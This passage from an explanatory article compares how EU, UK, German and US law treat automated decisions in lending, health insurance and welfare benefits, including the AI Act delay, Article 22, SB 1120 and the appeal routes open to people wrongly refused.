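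None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Governments confirmed the deal on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July. Even after December 2027, the duties won't apply to many older systems unless someone significantly changes their design, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

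The list also leaves out software that detects financial fraud, so a bank's system for freezing suspicious accounts isn't high-risk under the credit heading. It doesn't mention trading, public contracts or household agents. Private insurers' decisions on whether to pay for a treatment are missing too, because the insurance heading covers only risk assessment and pricing. The Act doesn't cover programs that only follow rules written by people, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt's averaging.

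EU liability law offers little help to people who suffer losses. In February 2025 the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme. That directive would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume that a product was defective if its complexity makes proof too difficult. But the revised directive compensates injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a family that lost only money because an agency's software refused its claim.

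### Looser in Britain, narrower in Germany

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, companies may generally automate important decisions on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data except "recognised legitimate interests". They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond, and provide a human reviewer if she asks. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including health records, so an automated refusal of a loan is easier to justify than an automated refusal of medical cover. A borrower can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, and its decision binds the lender if the borrower accepts it.

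In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows a public authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves no discretion or room for judgment. Software could refuse a grant to someone whose income exceeds a fixed limit, but an official would have to decide whether a son's illness excuses a missed deadline.

Harsh laws can pass this test more easily than lenient ones, though the test seems sensible. Section 35a allows a state to automate a rule that leaves officials no choice, such as an order to reclaim a whole year's childcare benefit over one lapse. Under a separate German provision for social benefits, an office may automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case individually. A person or program has to detect that reason, and the software that misread a payslip won't flag its own mistake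 as unusual.

### American notices and medical refusals

US law has no general right to a human decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days either why it refused her or that she can ask for the reasons. The reasons must be specific, so "you did not reach our required score" isn't enough. A lender that can't extract the true reasons from its model can't send an accurate notice, which makes Bossone's argument that an institution can't justify a decision that can't be justified from its algorithm close to a legal rule.

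The duty to explain refusals has a gap for borrowers who accept worse terms. If a woman who asked for a loan at 9% accepts an offer of 19%, the lender doesn't have to treat that as a refusal. It may have to tell her that her credit report affected the price, but she won't necessarily learn which facts raised it.

California regulates medical refusals much more directly. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed clinician competent in the relevant field may refuse, delay or reduce treatment on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed similar laws. The Medicare pilot also requires a clinician to review each refusal.

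SB 1120 doesn't set a minimum time for the review, and an insurer that rejects a request over a missing form isn't judging medical necessity. The law also leaves out many patients. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and in KFF's surveys about two thirds of workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Federal rules govern private Medicare plans.

Colorado took a broader approach in its 2024 AI law, which covered important decisions in lending, insurance, healthcare, government services and other fields, and required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of reasonable care but still requires notices, explanations of adverse decisions, and a chance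 to correct wrong data and ask for human review. It may face a federal challenge, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Three people with the same mistake

Suppose software overlooks a payslip in the file of an American borrower or an unemployed mother applying for benefits, or a scan in a patient's file. Each person could challenge the result roughly as follows.

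| | Borrower | Patient with private insurance | Benefit claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she learns | Main reasons for the refusal | Reason, and how to appeal | Reason, and how to ask for a hearing |
| Who must look again | Nobody | The insurer, then an independent reviewer | A hearing officer |
| What she can win | Damages, if the lender broke the law | The treatment | The benefit, with back pay |
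| Where it usually fails | No right to a new decision | Delay, and few people appeal | One hearing corrects one case |

The borrower has the weakest means of getting the decision corrected, but often the easiest alternative, since another lender may read her payslip properly. She can force a credit bureau to investigate a mistake in its own records, but the bureau can't correct the lender's misreading of her payslip. The lender can ignore her complaint, and if she applies again, the same software will probably make the same mistake. In the EU she would have a much better chance, because under Article 22 she could ask for an explanation and require the bank to have a person reconsider.

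Patients have the best formal protection. An insurer must usually decide an appeal about planned treatment within 30 days. An independent reviewer then has up to 45 days, and the insurer must follow the reviewer's decision. Urgent cases can take as little as 72 hours at each stage, but a patient whose case doesn't count as urgent could wait 75 days for an operation she needed immediately. She also needs a doctor willing to do the paperwork.

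The claimant can put her case to an official in person. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. People who already receive Medicaid can usually keep it during an appeal if they ask in time. The mother is applying for the first time, so she gets nothing while she waits. If the hearing officer finds the missing payslip, she gets her money, but the officer's decision helps nobody else, as happened with the Robodebt appeals. Wrongly accused claimants in Michigan could seek a common remedy only by suing together, which took almost nine years.

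A legislature could fix the shared weakness of all three routes by requiring operators to look for similar errors after a successful appeal. If a reviewer found that the software had missed a page, the operator would have to check which other files had the same fault, reopen those cases and report how many it had corrected. This would be easy with a fixed model, which the operator can rerun overnight. It would be harder with a language model, which may read the same page correctly the next time. Operators would also tend to define "the same fault" narrowly if they were allowed to define it themselves.

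### No ban on a whole domain

None of these laws keeps AI out of all decisions in money, healthcare, childcare or government. Article 22 applies in all four areas but has wide exceptions, and the AI Act allows high-risk software but attaches duties to it. The Act does ban some practices, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in unrelated settings. An agency might break that ban if it cut a family's childcare benefit because of the parents' social media posts, but would not if it cut the benefit because it misread a payslip.

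The strictest rules, such as California's on medical refusals, apply only to particular adverse decisions.
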